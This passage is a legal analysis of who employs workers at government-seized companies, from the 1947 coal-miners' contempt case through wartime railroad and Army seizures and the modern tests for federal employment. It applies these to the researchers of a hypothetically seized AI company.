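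Vinson and Harold Burton dissented because they saw no proof that the government had harmed the company financially. Stanley Reed voted for payment but rejected Black's principle, warning of "disastrous consequences" if the government had to absorb the losses of every failing railroad or mine it seized. So all three, who had made up the rest of the 1947 majority, declined to hold that the government ran the mines at its own risk.

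Vinson's two positions are consistent. In 1947 he treated profit and loss as nearly irrelevant to whether the government employed the miners, and in 1951 he was willing to leave the whole loss with the owner. Black and Douglas based their 1947 votes on the view that the government operated the mines for its own account, but that view did not win a majority in 1951.

### The duty to obey a disputed order

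Vinson also gave a ground for punishing Lewis and the union that would have applied even if the Norris-LaGuardia Act had barred the injunction. He held that while a court decides whether it has power over a case, it can order the parties to keep things as they are, and they must obey.

His main authority was *United States v. Shipp* (1906). A prisoner named Johnson was under sentence of death in Tennessee, and the Supreme Court ordered all proceedings against him halted while it considered his appeal. A mob then took him from the jail and lynched him. The sheriff, Shipp, was charged with contempt for conspiring with them. He argued that the Court had lacked jurisdiction over Johnson's appeal, so its order had no force. Justice Holmes answered that only the Court could decide whether it had jurisdiction, and that its order stood until it did.

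Lewis and the union received the restraining order about two and a half days before the strike deadline and filed no motion to set it aside. Vinson wrote that they had "acted at their peril" by judging the law for themselves.

He put two limits on this rule. First, it would not apply if the court's claim to jurisdiction were frivolous. Frankfurter, who agreed with this part of the opinion, gave the example of an ordinary strike against a private employer, where a judge could not issue an injunction merely by claiming to need time to think. Second, the rule preserves only convictions for criminal contempt. Civil contempt penalties are cancelled if a higher court later finds the order unlawful.

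Murphy thought the rule defeated the purpose of the Norris-LaGuardia Act. Congress had prohibited restraining orders in labor disputes because a short delay can break a strike, and a capable lawyer can always raise a serious doubt about jurisdiction. He also denied that this order had preserved existing conditions, since it required Lewis to withdraw his strike call.

Rutledge distinguished *Shipp* on its facts. The order in that case had turned out to be valid, and the lynching had ended Johnson's appeal, whereas Lewis's defiance did not stop any court from proceeding. He added that the federal contempt statute punished only disobedience of a "lawful" order. These are substantial objections, but only Murphy and Rutledge voted against the rule.

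For workers at a seized company, this part of the ruling may matter more than the part about their status. Even if a court eventually agreed that the government was not their employer, their union could still be punished for criminal contempt if it had meanwhile ignored an order on a point that was open to reasonable doubt.

### The fines

Goldsborough had followed the government's recommendation and fined the union $3.5 million, or $250,000 a day for fourteen days. The U.S. Supreme Court kept Lewis's fine at $10,000 but found that the record did not justify an unconditional fine of $3.5 million against the union. It cut the unconditional part to $700,000, as punishment for criminal contempt. The other $2.8 million became a civil penalty, which the union would owe only if it failed to comply within five days after the Court's mandate issued. To comply, the union had to withdraw the notice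 that ended the Krug-Lewis agreement and tell its members that it had done so.

Black and Douglas would have made all the fines conditional. Lewis had sent the miners back to work on December 7, and the two justices thought the threat of a fine would secure full compliance. They also believed the defendants had acted in good faith on a difficult legal question, and that many lawyers would have given them the same advice.

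Rutledge objected that the 1943 Act set a maximum fine of $5,000 for the same conduct, after a criminal jury trial. The union's fine was 140 times that amount. He found no criminal fine that large in earlier cases, and noted that treason was almost the only crime for which Congress had authorized one. He was just as troubled that Goldsborough had tried civil and criminal contempt together and imposed a single sum on each defendant. Rutledge called this a "criminal-civil hodgepodge."

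The ruling on the miners' status also deprived the defendants of a jury trial. The Norris-LaGuardia Act gives people accused of contempt the right to a jury in cases arising under it, and the government admitted that Lewis and the union would have had that right if the Act had governed their case. Vinson held that it did not, so a single judge could convict them.

### What the case decides and leaves open

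Vinson held that the Norris-LaGuardia Act does not apply where the government "has seized actual possession" of a facility and is operating it, and where its relationship with the workers "is that of employer and employee." The last condition presumably adds something, or he would not have needed it. On this reading, a seizure does not automatically make a company's staff government employees, even for the purpose of an injunction. A court would still have to look at who sets the terms of work and who has final control.

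The 1946 Krug-Lewis agreement supplied most of the evidence on whose employees the miners were. The Court did not have to decide whether staff would become federal employees if the government took possession of a company but left the owners to settle wages with them. In such a case, a government lawyer would quote Vinson's remark that a seized mine becomes a government facility as fully as if the government owned it. The workers' lawyer would answer that Vinson went on to discuss the agreement at length, which he would not have needed to do if possession were enough.

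The Court did not hold that the miners were federal employees under the statutes on appointments, pay or pensions. It expressed no view on whether the regulations about earnings and losses were valid, and it did not decide whether Lewis had been entitled to end the contract.

The union had also objected that the restraining order violated the Thirteenth Amendment, which prohibits involuntary servitude. Vinson did not discuss this. He dismissed all the defendants' remaining arguments in one sentence as without merit. The order did not require any individual miner to work, so the case does not settle whether a court could forbid an individual to quit.

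Vinson also relied heavily on Congress's intent in the War Labor Disputes Act, and the government's power to operate seized facilities under that Act ended in mid-1947. A president who seized a company under another law would have to show that Congress had intended the same relationship between the government and the workers.

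## How other wartime seizures classed the workers

The question of who employed workers at a seized business also came up outside the coal mines, usually because of something ordinary, such as an unpaid wage, a train collision or a union's request to bargain. The government went furthest in taking over a private workforce during the First World War, when it ran most of the country's railroads for more than two years.

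### The railroads from 1917 to 1920

President Wilson took possession of the railroads on December 28, 1917, under a 1916 law that allowed the president to take over transportation systems in wartime. He put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge as Director General of Railroads. McAdoo (1918), in *Report to the President*, counted 2,905 railroad companies with about 1.7 million employees at the end of 1916.

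At first very little changed for the railroad staff. Wilson's proclamation, reprinted in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919), left the companies' directors, officers and employees to run the trains "in the names of their respective companies" until McAdoo ordered otherwise. McAdoo's first general order let everyone keep the same duties, the same superiors and "the same terms of employment." If he had stopped there, the takeover would have looked much like the nominal seizures of the 1940s. President Truman's 1946 order for seizing the railroads, *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (Truman Library), uses the same phrase about company names.

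But McAdoo went much further in 1918. Quoting the proverb that "no man can serve two masters," he required the men who ran the railroads for him to give up any position as an officer or director of a railroad company. They now owed "direct and undivided responsibility and allegiance" to the Railroad Administration, the federal agency he headed. Many company officers moved to the agency. Others stayed with their companies to look after the stockholders and creditors, and no longer had any part in running the trains.

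McAdoo also took over the terms of work. *Rail Workers Granted Increase*, a 1918 newspaper report, says he decided to raise the pay of nearly two million railroad workers, backdated to January 1, at a probable cost of more than $300 million a year. A board with equal numbers of management and union members settled disputes over the train crews' agreements, and McAdoo decided when it deadlocked. He also restricted railroad workers' political activity, a rule more typical of government service than of a private railroad.

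The railroads' fares and freight charges also belonged to the United States, and the Railroad Administration paid the running costs out of them without needing an appropriation from Congress. Congress guaranteed the owners a yearly payment based on their earnings before the takeover. At the seized coal mines, by contrast, the companies kept the earnings.

### Ault's claim for wages

The Missouri Pacific Railroad discharged a worker named Ault in July 1918, while the government was running it. Ault had earned $2.50 a day and was owed $50. Arkansas law gave a railroad seven days to pay a discharged worker. After that, the worker's daily wage continued as a penalty until the railroad paid. Ault sued the company, and the trial court added the Director General as a second defendant and held both liable for the $50 and a penalty of $390.

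The company argued that it owed Ault nothing, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Missouri Pacific Railroad Company v. Ault* (1921). Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that McAdoo's orders had "completely separated" the companies from the management of their railroads, and that the employees were under the Railroad Administration's direction and "in no way controlled by their former employers." Under ordinary legal principles, a company with no control over the railroad or its staff was not liable for what happened there. Congress could perhaps have made the company liable anyway, but Brandeis found no clear sign that Congress had meant to.

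The government therefore owed the wages, which the Director General had never disputed, but not the penalty. Brandeis reasoned that Congress had allowed people to sue the government over the railroads to get compensation, but had not agreed to let anyone punish it. He noted that Director General McAdoo had chosen, in General Order No. 8, to enforce the law by punishing the individuals responsible for willful violations, since it would be "futile" to fine the government.

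Ault was therefore entitled to $50 plus interest instead of $440. His employer was solvent and admitted the debt, but he could not use the part of Arkansas law that gave employers a reason to pay on time.

Brandeis called the staff "the government's railway employees," and his phrase "former employers" suggests that the companies had stopped being employers, but the case was about who had to pay a debt. A federal appeals court had taken a similar approach to a collision in *Mardis v. Hines* (1920). It found that the negligence was the Director General's because the railroad's staff were in his service "in respect of everything that pertained to its causes and responsibilities," which ties their status to the accident.

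Neither court held that a brakeman or clerk had received a federal appointment. McAdoo reported in September 1918 that a uniform compensation, insurance and pension plan for railroad employees was still "under consideration," which suggests that the takeover had not simply moved these workers into the government's existing arrangements for its own staff.

Brandeis compared federal control of the railroads to a general receivership, and Justice Frankfurter later made the same comparison for the coal mines. A receiver is responsible for a business's debts while he holds it, so he can owe a worker wages without the worker becoming a civil servant.

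The government also took over the telephone and telegraph systems. Wilson's 1917 proclamation covered the lines that the railroads used, and McAdoo set the pay of railroad telegraphers. Postmaster General Albert Burleson took control of the commercial companies in 1918. A history published by All in One High School groups them with the railroads as utilities whose management the government assumed. Government management alone doesn't settle who employed the operators, because railroad staff still reported to company officers on company terms in January 1918, when McAdoo was already directing the railroads.

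### Plants the Army ran in the Second World War

During the Second World War the government seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times, according to the consulting firm WestExec. The Army handled many of these seizures. For example, *Executive Order 9496* (Roosevelt, 1944) covered the plants of eight companies in or near Toledo, Ohio, including the vehicle maker Willys-Overland. It authorized the secretary of war "to continue the employment of, or to employ, any persons" he needed. "To continue the employment of" suits a workforce that stays where it is, while "to employ" would let the Army hire people itself. Roosevelt also told the secretary to keep the existing terms of employment and, as was usual, the existing managers. The order therefore allowed the secretary to become an employer in the full sense but did not require it.

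Fairchild and Grossman (1959), in *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, the Army's official history of its wartime dealings with labor, explain that most companies cooperated after a seizure and ran the plant as the Army's agent. Their managers kept handling day-to-day grievances. If the union contract required arbitration, the Army stayed out of the earlier stages of a grievance. If the contract did not provide for arbitration, officers joined the last round of talks and usually followed the advice of an impartial outsider.

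Company managers could normally still discipline and dismiss workers. But in the tense first days of some seizures, officers insisted on approving any serious punishment because some supervisors were eager to use the Army's presence to retaliate against strikers. The officers usually dropped this requirement once the situation calmed down.

Some seized plants ran on company money and others on government money. The Army advised officers handing back a plant to leave at the end of a shift if the government was funding operations, and during a shift if the company was. Fairchild and Grossman don't explain the difference. Perhaps leaving at the end of a shift spared the government from splitting a day's payroll with the company.

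The Army also kept out of bargaining over new terms. At Air Associates, an aircraft parts company it seized in October 1941, officers pressed the board of directors to replace the management but left the new president to negotiate with the union. They wanted to look impartial, and they thought the people who would have to live with a contract should negotiate it. The War Labor Disputes Act later required the seizing agency to keep existing terms, with limited exceptions, unless the War Labor Board changed them. When a union asked the Army for better terms, officers generally told it to apply to the War Labor Board. They gave the board the facts but no opinion.

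A typical Army plant therefore had nothing like the Krug-Lewis agreement, so a government lawyer would have had far less evidence that the government had taken the employer's place there.

### Companies that refused to cooperate

The Army could not stay in the background when a company's managers refused to help. It first faced this problem in August 1942 at the S. A. Woods Company of Boston, which made shells and woodworking machinery. The company had rejected a War Labor Board order that included a "maintenance of membership" clause, which required union members to stay in the union. Production had not stopped, but Acting Secretary of War Robert Patterson thought no company could be allowed to defy the board.

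Once the Army held the plant, it had to consider whether the workers were now federal employees. Fairchild and Grossman report doubts about whether the War Department could lawfully apply the membership clause to "employees on a federal payroll." There was similar doubt about using federal funds for a backdated raise that the company had already accepted. If the workers had become federal employees, they might have lost the clause and the raise, which the government had seized the plant to give them.

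The War Department got around the problem by deciding, in late September 1942, to have another private company run the plant as its agent. The Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, agreed to sign a contract with the union that contained the board's terms and the promised raise, and it ran the plant until the end of August 1945. Because the workers now had a private employer to bargain with, the department never had to settle whether those terms could apply to workers on a federal payroll. The Army did not use this method again.

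Montgomery Ward resisted more stubbornly. The Commerce Department held its Chicago properties for about two weeks in the spring of 1944, and the Army seized a larger group on December 28. Sewell Avery and his managers refused to cooperate with the Army, which took control of the company's records and discharged store managers and senior supervisors. The Army also seized several establishments that were not directly involved in the dispute but were essential to the business.

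At Montgomery Ward, the Army took over the power to dismiss and fired managers, whereas at a cooperative plant an officer might veto a manager's decision to fire someone. Time reported that posters in the company's seized Chicago plant prohibited firing any employee without the government's approval, and that a junior executive who tore one down went to jail. Fairchild and Grossman describe the company supervisors who stayed on as "employed by the War Department." The historians may have used the phrase loosely, but those supervisors did now answer to the War Department.

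The ordinary workers' status is less clear. The company had banned union activity and union bulletin boards on its premises, and the union argued that this violated the National Labor Relations Act. The Army asked the National Labor Relations Board for a ruling and promptly applied it. Since the Act does not cover federal employees, the officers probably didn't think the staff had become federal employees under that law. But they may just have chosen to follow the rules that would have bound the company.

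The union also wanted information on individual wage rates, which the company had refused to give. The labor board advised that the Act did not require the Army to provide it. The Justice Department concluded that providing it would not change the existing terms of employment, and the War Labor Board considered it good practice. The Army then gave the union the figures.

The workers waited a long time for the rest of what the War Labor Board had ordered. A federal district court ruled the seizure illegal but kept things as they were pending an appeal. Until an appeals court reversed the ruling in June 1945, the Army did little about the union's main demands for fear of harming its case. Uncertainty over the status of the company's revenues then slowed progress, but the Army had put most of the demands into effect by the time it left in October.

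### Company guards under military law

In two 1947 cases, the Supreme Court considered workers whom the Army partly controlled at plants the government had not seized. The War Department required some war contractors to enroll their plant guards as civilian auxiliaries to the military police. In Indianapolis, E. C. Atkins & Co., which made saws, tools and armor plate, had to expand its guard force from about six to sixty-four. The guards voted for a union, and the company refused to bargain with it, arguing that the guards were not its employees.

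The government controlled these guards more tightly in some ways than it had controlled the miners. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. E. C. Atkins & Co* (1947), each guard signed an agreement with the United States, promised to support the Constitution and accepted that he was subject to military law. A court-martial could try him if no other punishment would work. The Army could veto his hiring or dismissal and could call him out in an emergency, even away from his own plant.

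The company, however, kept the guards on its ordinary payroll and set their pay. It bore the cost because its government contracts did not reimburse its actual costs. It recruited the guards and could start the process of dismissing them, though the Army had to approve. It also remained responsible for Social Security and workers' compensation. Army rules normally limited drill to an hour a week. The Army issued only three general orders to the guards at these plants, and their civilian chiefs gave all the specific ones.

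Justice Murphy, writing for the majority, held that a guard's status depended on how much control the Army had taken, not on militarization alone. If the company still controlled wages, hours and promotions, a union had something to bargain about, and the guards remained company employees under the National Labor Relations Act. If the Army had taken control of all those matters, the guards "may lose their status as private employees."

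The company objected that the War Department had forced it to hire the extra men. Murphy answered that the company had chosen to take the contracts, and that this requirement was no different from a requirement to employ more chemists. By that reasoning, a company can be the employer of people the government made it hire.

The Court was reviewing a decision by the National Labor Relations Board, and it asked only whether the board had a reasonable basis in the evidence and the law. The ruling therefore supports the private status of such workers less strongly than if the justices had decided the question afresh. They also gave weight to the board's experience, since it had certified unions for militarized guards in more than 105 cases and reported no danger to the war effort in any of them.

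The Court began hearing argument in *Atkins* the day after it ruled against the miners' union. The two decisions are more consistent than their results suggest, because in each the majority found that whoever controlled the terms of work was the employer. Krug had settled the miners' pay with their union, while Atkins set the pay of its own guards. Vinson, who had written the miners' ruling, dissented in *Atkins* along with Frankfurter and Jackson. They largely adopted the lower court's view that militarized guards were not company employees and that making the company bargain with them would probably harm the public.

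In the second case, *Labor Board v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a steel company's guards as company employees, even though they had gone through the same enrollment and later become deputy city policemen. The guards could choose the same union that represented the production workers.

Congress was reconsidering the guards' status at about the same time. Jensen notes in a law review article that the House version of the Taft-Hartley Act, the 1947 revision of federal labor law, would have classed plant police as supervisors and denied them employees' rights, while the Senate version kept them out of the supervisor category. Congress could therefore have changed the guards' status under labor law without changing who paid them or gave them orders.

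### The steel mills in 1952

President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a nationwide strike, and he left the company presidents in charge.

The War Labor Disputes Act's rule on existing terms, which had applied at the wartime plants, was no longer in force, so the steelworkers' terms under federal control depended on what Truman and his commerce secretary ordered. This gave the government more room to act as an employer than the Army had at Montgomery Ward. It also alarmed the companies, which might have to pay higher wages when they got their mills back. The Supreme Court then ruled that Truman had no power to seize the mills, but did not decide who had employed the steelworkers in the meantime.

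### Comparing the cases

| Workers | Governing order | Who paid them | Who could dismiss them | Court or agency view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad staff, 1917–1920 | Wilson's proclamation and McAdoo's general orders | The Railroad Administration, from railroad revenue | Managers answerable to McAdoo | The government was liable for their wages and negligence |
| Staff of cooperative Army-run plants | A seizure order for each dispute, such as the Toledo order | The company or the government, depending on the plant | Company managers, sometimes with Army approval | The Army kept existing terms and left bargaining to others |
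| S. A. Woods staff, 1942–1945 | Roosevelt's seizure order | Presumably the Murray Company, once it took over | Presumably the Murray Company, as the Army's agent | The War Department doubted that a federal payroll could carry the union's terms |
| Montgomery Ward staff, 1944–1945 | Roosevelt's seizure order | The business, though the status of its revenues was uncertain | The Army, which discharged managers | The Army followed a labor board ruling on union activity |
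| Militarized plant guards | War Department regulations, without a seizure | The company | The company, with Army approval | The guards were company employees under labor law |

In the cases that reached a court, control over pay and daily work was a better guide to who the employer was than an oath or the wording of a takeover order. Wilson's proclamation left the railroad workers serving in their companies' names, and only McAdoo's later orders made the government responsible for their wages. The miners' case had shown that the source of the money mattered less than control.

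The Army's seizures are weaker evidence because officers usually managed to avoid the question. But their caution at S. A. Woods suggests that federal status did not always benefit workers. Workers there might have lost a union clause and a raise because of it, just as Ault lost his $390 because the government was his employer.

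## The legal tests for federal employment today

Congress enacted its present general definition of a federal employee in 1966, nineteen years after the miners' case. That definition governs the civil service laws. Separate statutes covering negligence, collective bargaining and workplace injuries define federal employees differently.

### Appointment to the civil service

The civil service definition is section 2105 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. A federal employee under it must meet three conditions:

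- An authorized official has appointed her in the civil service.
- She performs a federal function under a law or an executive act.
- One of the officials who could have appointed her supervises her work.

The authorized officials include the president, members of the armed forces, the head of a "Government controlled corporation" and anyone who is already a federal employee.

The second and third conditions could be easy to meet at a seized company, since an official who took over a research program under a presidential order might be supervising federal work from the first day. The appointment is much harder to establish, as Raymond Acosta and his colleagues found.

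They worked for a Navy intelligence unit that began in 1968. The Navy wanted to hire, move and dismiss people without regard to the civil service laws, so it set up its own personnel system. It recruited partly through disguised newspaper advertisements, and applicants did not learn that the job was with the government until a hiring board had decided to recommend them. Some then signed contracts with the Navy, and others with companies it had created as cover.

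The recruits carried government identification and official passports that described them as federal employees. Naval officers or their subordinates supervised the recruits and decided whether to keep them. The recruits' pay closely followed civil service rules and came from congressional appropriations. But their contracts called them independent contractors, private insurers underwrote their pensions, and nobody completed the usual civil service forms.

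In 1979 they asked the Office of Personnel Management to count their years in the unit toward a federal pension. The office refused. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals in such cases, agreed that nobody had appointed them but would have credited the years anyway, because a federal personnel manual allowed credit for contract service.

The Federal Circuit reversed the board in *Constance Horner, Director, Office of Personnel Management, Petitioner, v. Raymond Acosta* (1986). Both sides agreed that the recruits had performed a federal function under federal supervision, so the only question was whether they had been appointed. The court required "definite, unconditional action by an authorized federal official" that placed a particular person in a particular civil service position. This usually means a signed government form. Formal selection letters had been enough in an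 earlier case, but those letters had clearly offered civil service positions.

This strictness comes partly from the statute's wording, which joins the three conditions with "and." The Federal Circuit quoted an earlier ruling that an "abundance of federal function and supervision" cannot make up for a missing appointment. Older Supreme Court decisions add a reason more closely related to public money, which is that nobody is entitled to the benefits of a government position until duly appointed to it. Without that rule, an officer could unintentionally put a contractor on the federal pension rolls by giving him orders for long enough.

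The rule lets an agency get an employee's work and avoid an employer's obligations by leaving out the paperwork. The recruits argued that the commander's decision to hire them was the real appointment and that the documents were "window dressing." They cited *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which an official never received his commission. The court answered that in *Marbury* the president had nominated the man, the Senate had consented, and the commission was complete except for delivery. The recruits' contracts also weakened their case. The board found that they understood, or should have understood, that they were not taking regular civil service jobs.

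The position of a seized company's staff is closer to that of an electronics technician who worked at Air Force bases from 1949 to 1963. RCA, a private company, hired and paid him, but military officers interviewed him, directed his work and could have had him removed. In June 1963 he resigned from RCA and started a civil service job the next day with much the same duties. He later claimed a federal pension for his years at RCA, and the Court of Claims rejected the claim. His federal service resumed only with the civil service job, because he had no federal appointment while he worked for RCA. The judges had to decide "whose employee" he was, so they thought it irrelevant that he was obviously an employee.

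Government ownership of a company would not necessarily make its staff federal employees. In the Federal Circuit's *Watts v. Office of Personnel Management*, a worker at a CIA-owned company claimed civil service retirement benefits because of that ownership. The court held that the appointment requirement excludes people whose services the government has merely retained by contract.

The clause on government controlled corporations may give workers at a seized company a better argument. If the seizure turned the company into such a corporation, its head would be one of the officials who can appoint people, and a worker might argue that a job offer the head had signed was an appointment. The argument would probably fail, because the appointment must still be "in the civil service." In Acosta's case, officials of the Navy's cover companies had signed some of the contracts, and this did not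 help the recruits. The clause might be more useful to a government that wanted to make the staff federal employees, since the company's head could perhaps sign the appointments.

Congress can also override the general definition. Section 2105 expressly includes people who have worked without a break in the midshipmen's laundry at the Naval Academy since before October 1996. Postal workers generally do not count as employees. Under many personnel laws, the staff of shops on military bases do not count either, although the shops are part of the federal government. Congress could write a similar clause for the staff of seized AI companies.

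### Responsibility for negligence

The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the United States for harm that government employees negligently cause in the course of their work. The Act's definition of government employees includes the staff of federal agencies and "persons acting on behalf of a federal agency in an official capacity," even if they serve temporarily or without pay. Neither group needs an appointment to qualify. Federal agencies include "corporations primarily acting as instrumentalities or agencies of the United States," but not contractors.

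The Supreme Court explained who is a contractor in two cases. Reagan Logue, a federal prisoner awaiting trial, killed himself in 1968 in a Texas county jail that held federal prisoners under contract. His parents sued the United States, partly because the jailers had not watched him closely enough. The contract required the county to follow federal rules on discipline, medical care and visits, and it let federal officials inspect the jail.

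In *Logue v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the jailers were not government employees. The test was whether the government had the authority "to control the detailed physical performance of the contractor," and it had no such authority over the jail's staff. The parents could still pursue their claim that a deputy federal marshal, who was clearly a federal employee, had himself been negligent.

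In the second case, a local antipoverty council arranged for volunteers to drive some of the children on an outing in Ohio, and a boy named Joseph Orleans was hurt when one of the cars hit a parked truck. A federal agency provided all the council's cash and issued extensive regulations. It had once withheld funds until the council reorganized and got a new chairman. An appeals court thought this funding and control were enough to make the government responsible.

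The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Orleans* (1976). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that what mattered was whether an organization's "day-to-day operations are supervised by the Federal Government," and that federal money and federal standards were not decisive. He cited an earlier case about civilian caretakers of National Guard aircraft, who were state employees even though the United States owned the planes and paid their wages.

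Unlike the jail and the council, a seized company has not chosen to sell a service or accept a grant. A remark in Justice William Rehnquist's *Logue* opinion fits its situation better. The government had argued that the words "acting on behalf of" were meant for special situations, such as the "dollar-a-year" man, who serves the government without pay, and the worker whom a private employer pays but a federal agency directly supervises. Rehnquist found some support for this reading in the records of Congress, but he did not have to decide whether it was right because no agency supervised the jailers.

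It is harder to know how much of a seized workforce the Act would cover. *Logue* depended on what the contract authorized federal officials to do. If authority is enough, a seizure order that empowered a cabinet secretary to operate the company would arguably bring everyone there under the Act, including people who never met an official. A court could reach the same result by treating the company as an instrumentality of the United States. But if a court looked for actual daily supervision, which is the more natural reading of *Orleans*, most workers at a nominally seized company would remain private employees under the Act. This outcome seems more likely where the old managers still run the business, because Burger also insisted that courts respect the exception for contractors.

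### The labor act when the owners keep title

The *National Labor Relations Act*, as published by the National Labor Relations Board, excludes "the United States or any wholly owned Government corporation" from its definition of an employer. The federal age discrimination law, reprinted in *Appendix* (2018), a Supreme Court filing, has nearly the same exclusion.

In a seizure the private owners keep title, so the company does not become a wholly owned government corporation. Its workers lose the labor act's protection only if the United States itself has become their employer, and the act's exclusion of government employers contains no test for deciding that. The workers could cite their contracts and pay slips as evidence that the company still employs them. The company might reply that it now takes orders from the federal government and is their employer in name only.

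The Reynolds Corporation ran a naval ordnance plant in Milledgeville, Georgia, during the Second World War. The Navy owned the plant, the materials and the finished ammunition, and paid the company's costs plus a fixed fee. The Army and Navy had reserved the power to approve payroll costs and wage scales at such plants, and to control which union the contractor recognized. After the labor board found that Reynolds had committed unfair labor practices, the company argued that it was the employer "in only a technical sense" and that the United States was "the substantial employer."

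In *National Labor Relations Board v. Reynolds Corp* (1946), the Fifth Circuit called the point doubtful and left it open. It told the board to consider the Navy contract and the labor policy, which the board's examiner had excluded as irrelevant. By then the war was over and the Navy had the plant back, so the main practical issue was back pay for five workers, which the United States would reportedly have to pay. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Reynolds Corp* (1948), the same court found too little evidence of unfair practices to support an order reinstating four workers with back pay.

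The labor board does not seem to have thought a seizure ended its authority. On May 29, 1946, a week after Krug took possession of the coal mines, it certified a union for the supervisors at Jones & Laughlin's four mines. This is modest evidence, because the hearing and the election came before the seizure, and Judge Clark declined to rule on whether the certificate was proper.

Courts that followed *Labor Board v. E. C. Atkins & Co* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court's plant guards case, would look mainly at who controls pay and hours. A seized company that still set its own salaries would probably remain the employer under the labor act. If a government official settled salaries with the staff, as Krug did with the miners, the exclusion would be much more likely to apply.

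### Injuries at a seized workplace

Federal employees hurt at work claim compensation under a federal system, while most private employees claim under state law. The Krug-Lewis agreement kept the miners under state law, but Vinson still listed this among the terms that made the government look like their employer. The term is better evidence that the government made an employer's decisions than that it brought the miners into the federal system.

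In March 1947, the month of the Supreme Court's ruling, a mine in Centralia, Illinois, exploded while under government control. Under the agreement, families would ordinarily seek compensation under Illinois law, regardless of what the Court had decided about strikes. They could also, in principle, sue the United States for negligence, because the Tort Claims Act covered claims that had arisen from 1945 on. To win, a family would have had to show that a federal official had been negligent, or that the mine's private managers were acting for the government within the meaning of the Act.

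A worker who brought such a suit today might first need a decision on whether the federal compensation system covers her injury. *United States v. Martinez* describes rulings that if there is substantial doubt about coverage, the court should send the question to the agency that runs the system before deciding the negligence claim. If the system clearly does not cover the injury, the court can go ahead. A worker at a seized company who argued that she was a federal employee might therefore delay her own lawsuit.

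### One researcher under several laws

Suppose a researcher joined an AI company two years before the government seized it. The private owners keep title, and the company still pays her the same salary under the same contract. A federal official now chooses her experiments, tells her how to run them and checks the results every day. Nobody has given her a federal appointment.

| Law | Her likely status | Main reason | What could change it |
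|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service laws | Private employee | Nobody has appointed her | A formal appointment |
| Federal Tort Claims Act | Government employee on that project | The official controls her work in detail | The official only sets goals and inspects results |
| National Labor Relations Act | Probably a private employee | The company still sets her pay | The government takes over pay and bargaining |
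| Age discrimination law | Probably a private employee | She still works for a company with private owners | Nationalization |
| Injury compensation | Probably under state law | The company's coverage continues | A decision that the federal system covers her |
| The 1947 test for injunctions | Uncertain | An official directs her, but the company sets her terms | A contract like the Krug-Lewis agreement |

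The difference between these answers would matter if something went wrong. Suppose the official told her to run an experiment, she set it up carelessly, and it disabled a hospital's computers. The hospital could argue that she was acting on behalf of a federal agency, so the United States was responsible. If the company then fired her for organizing a union, she could argue to the labor board that she was the company's employee. The two arguments are consistent because the Tort Claims Act depends on who controlled the work, and the labor act on who her employer is.

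Her status under the Tort Claims Act might vary with her tasks. If she spent her afternoons working on a product under the company's own managers, an accident during that work would look much more like a private company's negligence. Her civil service status would not change with her tasks, because it requires an appointment, and supervision cannot substitute for one.

If the government bought every share of a company but kept it as a separate corporation, the National Labor Relations Act would stop applying to its employees, because the company would be a wholly owned government corporation. Under *Watts*, however, government ownership alone would not entitle them to civil service pensions. They could lose their private bargaining rights without becoming civil servants, unless Congress wrote rules for the new corporation or another statute covered them.

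A real appointment would settle her status under the civil service laws, but it would also bring federal rules on pay, stock and speech.

### How far the 1947 reasoning reaches

The Norris-LaGuardia Act, which Vinson interpreted in 1947, does not define "government employee." Judges have less freedom to decide who counts as one when Congress has defined the term.

Vinson's reading of the Clayton Act, which also limits injunctions against strikes, shows the difference between an employer in fact and an employer under a statute. The Act applies to disputes between "an employer and employees." Vinson refused to read "employer" as including the United States because Congress had not mentioned the government, yet in the same opinion he found that the government stood in an employer's place toward the miners.

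His reasoning fits the National Labor Relations Act best, because that law excludes the United States as an employer but contains no test for when the government has become one. A lawyer could use the same evidence as in 1947, such as who bargained over pay and who could remove the managers. A finding that the government was the employer would take away the workers' protection under the act and help the government get an injunction against them.

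Vinson's reasoning only partly applies under the Tort Claims Act. He treated "ultimate control" over the mines as enough, but *Logue* and *Orleans* require control over the details of the work. Under that test, a miner who took his daily orders from a company foreman might well have been a private employee, even though the government had negotiated his wages.

Section 2105 requires an appointment, and the 1947 reasoning, which Vinson limited to the purposes of that case, cannot replace it. The Federal Circuit has since rejected the idea that ordinary master-servant law can satisfy the statute.

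But section 2105 defines an employee only "for the purpose of this title," which means the federal personnel laws. The researcher could therefore lose a claim to a federal pension because nobody appointed her, yet still face an injunction on the theory that she worked for the government.

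## Ways Washington could take control of an AI company and who would employ its staff

President Truman seized the coal mines under the War Labor Disputes Act, which has expired, and Congress has not replaced it with a general power to seize companies. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would need another law authorizing it, because the Supreme Court held in 1952 that Truman could not seize the steel mills on his own authority.

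### The steel case

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to order a seizure must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in labor disputes. Justice Jackson added that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress.

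Justice Tom Clark, who had argued the government's side in the miners' case as attorney general, also voted against Truman. He thought a president might be able to act alone in a grave emergency, but not if Congress had already set a procedure for handling it. Truman had not followed the procedure in a 1948 law that let the president seize a plant whose owner refused a defense order. That law is still in force, so Clark's reasoning would count against a president who seized an AI company's computers without following it.

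Nearly eight weeks passed between Truman's order and the ruling. The staff of an AI company could work under federal control for a similar period before a court found it unlawful.

The remaining routes differ in how much control they give the government and in who would employ the staff.

| Route | Legal basis in December 2026 | Who would direct the work | Likely employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under the Defense Production Act | In force until December 11 | The company's managers | The company |
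| Seizure after a refused defense order | The 1948 law | A federal agency, perhaps through the old managers | Uncertain, and possibly the government for some purposes |
| Shareholding | An agreement with the company | The company's board and managers | The company |
| Conservatorship | None for AI companies | A federal agency in place of the board | The company |
| Government laboratory run by a contractor | A purchase or a new law | The contractor, on work a department sets | The contractor |
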